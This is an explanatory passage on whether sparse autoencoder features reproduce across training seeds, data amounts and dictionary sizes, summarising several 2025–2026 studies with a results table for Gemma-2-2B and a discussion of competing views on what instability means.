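Good reconstruction doesn't show that training has converged on reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK selects the largest scores across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

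| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | L1 penalty, same partner | L1 penalty, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction converged much earlier. The researchers replaced the language model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of its predictive performance remained. For BatchTopK, this was on average 0.7 percentage points below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.2 points below at 25 million.

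The number of matches depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK on Pythia-160M with 50 million tokens, 62 per cent of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3, 38 per cent at 0.5 and 15 per cent at 0.7. With less data, an SAE may therefore learn recognisable versions of many reference features, but with somewhat different directions.

These runs may have shared their initial weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs shared initial weights, the table probably overstates how many features would reappear with a new seed. A similar problem affects comparisons between published SAEs. The GemmaScope team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for the whole collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that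 this helped other researchers match features between layers.

### Different dictionary sizes and random networks

Even if every seed gave the same features, they could still depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes in 2025. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask's team found that the features changed with dictionary size and concluded that SAE latents aren't canonical units. A latent in a small dictionary may split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. A second SAE can also break the atoms of the first into more specific parts. If a small dictionary always finds a latent for fruit and a large one always finds separate latents for apples and bananas, we can't tell from agreement between seeds which description the model uses.

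Another control tests whether the features reflect anything the language model has learned. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also produce features with plausible automatic descriptions. The activations of a random network still depend on its input words, so a latent can respond to a particular word. A convincing description therefore isn't evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept during training.

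Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2. The automatic descriptions could still score highly on the random network, but the share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of thresholds. Both networks had the same architecture, so this difference in stability depended on what GPT-2 had learned. But runs can also agree on an absorbed feature, so a stable feature isn't necessarily a variable in the model's computation.

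### The dispute over what instability means

Some researchers hope to use SAEs to list all the features in a model, which might let us verify claims such as "this model will never lie". Instability between runs is a serious objection. If another seed gives different features that reconstruct equally well, we have no reason to regard the features from either run as the model's own variables. We also can't conclude that a model lacks a concept just because one SAE has no latent for it, since the next run may find one.

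On this reading, we can still make claims about the model, but only about what runs with different seeds have in common, such as a feature or a subspace. If the runs share only a plane, we can say that the model uses those two dimensions, but we can't pick two directions in the plane and call them the model's concepts.

Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, one of several ways to divide it into categories. On this view, we can use a latent without claiming it is unique. For example, if adding an atom to the activations reliably makes a model write in French, that is a fact about the model even if no other run finds the same atom. We can also use latents to detect concepts or suggest hypotheses, provided we test the results on the model itself.

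Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more valuable if its parts are stable. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret the features again after every training run, and they can't easily reproduce one another's explanations of how features work together. Even researchers who don't expect to find a unique list therefore have a strong reason to measure stability and report it for individual features. An overall verdict on SAEs is also less useful given the evidence from GPT-2, where the same dictionary contains features that return in almost every run and others that almost never do.
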